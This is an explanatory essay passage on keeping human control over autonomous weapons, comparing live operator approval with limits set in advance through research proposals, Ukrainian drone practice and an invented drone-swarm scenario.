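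In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described acceptable weapons as those that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. Articles in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, have argued that AI should assist commanders and leave the final decision to them. These articles show what the leadership wants officers to think, but they are poor evidence of how Chinese systems behave. The researchers in Shijiazhuang kept their virtual commander inside the laboratory, which fits the official position.

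When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no inspections or technical requirements, and it covers only the decision to fire. In 1980 and 1983, the errors were in the warnings people received before any such decision. An early version of the Political Declaration asked states to keep people involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use, but the final version left this out.

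### Why approval at the end may come too late

Supporters of live takeover argue that only a person who is present can notice what the designers did not foresee. Petrov thought an attack with five missiles made no sense, a judgment the warning system had not been programmed to make. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has asked for effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, so that people can intervene and deactivate them in time. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

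In their Breaking Defense article, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that a final veto is too narrow. By the time the operator is asked for approval, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. An operator who sees three possible strikes can reject all of them, but may never learn that the software discarded a fourth option, such as waiting. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that made the software attractive.

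Annett and Giordano propose what they call Synthesized Command and Control, in which commanders translate their intent into constraints and weights that shape everything the software does. They divide the software's behaviour by how quickly it changes. Slow parts include the purpose of the mission and the rules it has to obey, and fast parts include reactions to whatever has just appeared. In symbols,

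S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Here f is how quickly a type of behaviour changes, A(f) is how strongly the software would show that behaviour if left alone, W(f) is the weight the commander gives it, and S(f) is how strongly the software shows it after weighting. The weighting works much like a stereo equaliser. Suppose a drone's tendency to keep to its assigned area and its tendency to chase new vehicles both have a strength of 10. With weights of 1 and 0.2, the first stays at 10 and the second falls to 2.

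But speed is a poor guide to danger. Dodging a missile and firing at a bus that has just come into view are both fast reactions, so a weight based on speed alone would reduce both. A low weight also only makes a forbidden action less likely, whereas a machine-enforced boundary can block it. In the article's diagram, influence shifts from supervision to the autonomous system as conditions change faster. This is the most worrying detail, because surprises are most likely in those conditions. Annett and Giordano report no tests, so it is unclear whether the weights would work as intended.

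In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) offers a more concrete way to make decisions beforehand. Patients can write an advance care directive that sets out which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt suggests that commanders could similarly write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system, with expert advice and without the pressure of an incoming missile.

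She wants commanders to learn how the system behaves before they sign anything. A cyber defence program acts too fast to follow, so they would watch a slowed-down simulation and work through each decision. An underwater drone on a long patrol does almost nothing for weeks, so they would watch a sped-up one. For a swarm, they would test many risky situations in simulation and use the results to decide what the swarm may do. Her chapter proposes only the method and leaves the specific limits for each weapon to others.

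The medical comparison also has a weakness that favours live takeover. A doctor applies a care directive at the bedside and can see when the patient has an illness the directive does not cover. When a weapon applies its directive automatically, nobody is there to notice such a gap. The people it might harm also had no say in the directive, whereas patients decide about their own bodies.

Hepworth and colleagues base their model on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose, the method and the intended result, sets the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the details. Hepworth and colleagues argue that "meaningful human control", the usual demand in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes that machines have little autonomy and that operators micromanage them. They think people should instead command machines as the machines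 become more capable.

A good lieutenant with orders to hold a bridge until noon will realise that the orders no longer make sense if the unit they were protecting has already crossed, but software that only measures its distance from the bridge will stay. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by answering "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Mission command also includes monitoring the situation after giving the order, so someone still has to notice a surprise.

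### What operators face in Ukraine

Advocates of advance limits often point to the number of targets. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. But the CSIS description of a typical mission suggests a shortage of people more than too many targets to examine. Three to six people work on one small attack drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike. Ten drones flying at once would need 30 to 60 people if they shared no crew.

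Bondar and Mande, who advocate more autonomy, predict that people will be unable to keep up with the data and pace of future drone warfare. There is stronger evidence of overload from the war with Iran. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Glavcom, US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Several analysts could have worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

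Ukraine provides better evidence of another problem, operators losing contact with their drones. Jamming, hills and distance can all cut the radio link, and CSIS reports that most drones then crash or drift off course. An operator can't take over a drone that no longer receives commands. In June 2025, Ukrainian operators attacking Russian airfields chose the final targets on their screens, but software let the drones adjust their flight and complete the attack if the signal failed, according to Just Security. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia's V2U drone can choose targets without an operator.

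Software can also help operators see more. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians on a shared map, and helps distinguish friendly forces from enemy ones. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers, and grew as units asked for more.

### One mission under two designs

In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the current US definitions, it is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers hunting the tanks one by one.

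The rest of this example is invented. When the swarm arrives at 10:20, four of the formation's eight tanks are in open fields, two are beside houses in a village, and two are driving towards the brigade. Friendly soldiers captured those last two ten minutes ago and are bringing them back, which nobody planned for. The drones have enough battery to wait three minutes, but after 90 seconds the enemy jams the radio link.

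In the first design, one operator has to approve every attack and spends 30 seconds on each tank. Reviewing all eight would take four minutes, so the operator would run out of time even without jamming. The software shows the moving tanks first because they might get away. The operator sees friendly soldiers waving from the turrets and rejects both attacks, then approves an attack on a tank in the fields. The link then fails, and the drones hold fire on the other five.

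In the second design, the commander sets limits before launch, and the drones need no further approval to attack within them. They may attack only this model of tank, within 3 km of the original sighting, before 10:30, and at least 200 m from any building.

| Tanks | Live approval | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Four in the fields | One destroyed, three escape | Four destroyed |
| Two beside houses | Left alone because nobody reviewed them | Left alone because of the 200 m limit |
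| Two captured by friendly soldiers | Spared | Attacked |

The limits set in advance work well until the situation differs from what the commander imagined. The captured tanks fall within the limits on model, area and time. The commander could have barred attacks on tanks driving towards the brigade, but that would also have barred attacks on enemy tanks advancing to attack it.

Live approval saved the soldiers, but it let three enemy tanks escape, and those tanks could kill other soldiers later. The outcome also depended partly on luck. If the software had shown the tanks in the fields first, the link would have failed before the operator reached the captured ones. The commander's advance order to hold fire when the link fails would then have saved the soldiers. With the opposite default, the drones would have attacked the soldiers.

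A mixed design could do better by making the approval lapse if the formation breaks up. Suppose the first drone arrives at 10:18 and reports that the tanks have scattered. The operator then makes one decision instead of eight, on whether the attack should still go ahead. The operator has two minutes before the other drones arrive and can check a shared map for friendly soldiers. If the soldiers have reported the capture, the operator closes the road to the drones and approves the rest of the attack. If they haven't, the map won't help, and only someone watching the video is likely to notice them.

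Devitt describes an Australian robot boat, the Bluebottle, that already divides the work in a similar way. It patrols by itself, and a person takes remote control when it needs collision avoidance or other oversight. A boat at sea can usually wait much longer for an answer than a drone with three minutes of battery.

The enemy could also exploit the mixed design. Once enemy commanders learned that scattering triggers a request for approval, they could scatter their tanks and jam the link every time. They could also exploit fixed limits by parking within 200 m of a house. In a letter to the Pentagon about the Directive, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation by adversaries who want to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. A commander would therefore need to change the limits between missions and keep them secret.

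If the drones killed the soldiers in the captured tanks, investigators would have to decide who was responsible. Under Devitt's conditions, commanders are not morally responsible for a result they could not have foreseen. A written directive would at least show what they had considered. If captured tanks had appeared in an exercise a month earlier and nobody had changed the limits, it would be hard to argue that the deaths were unforeseeable.
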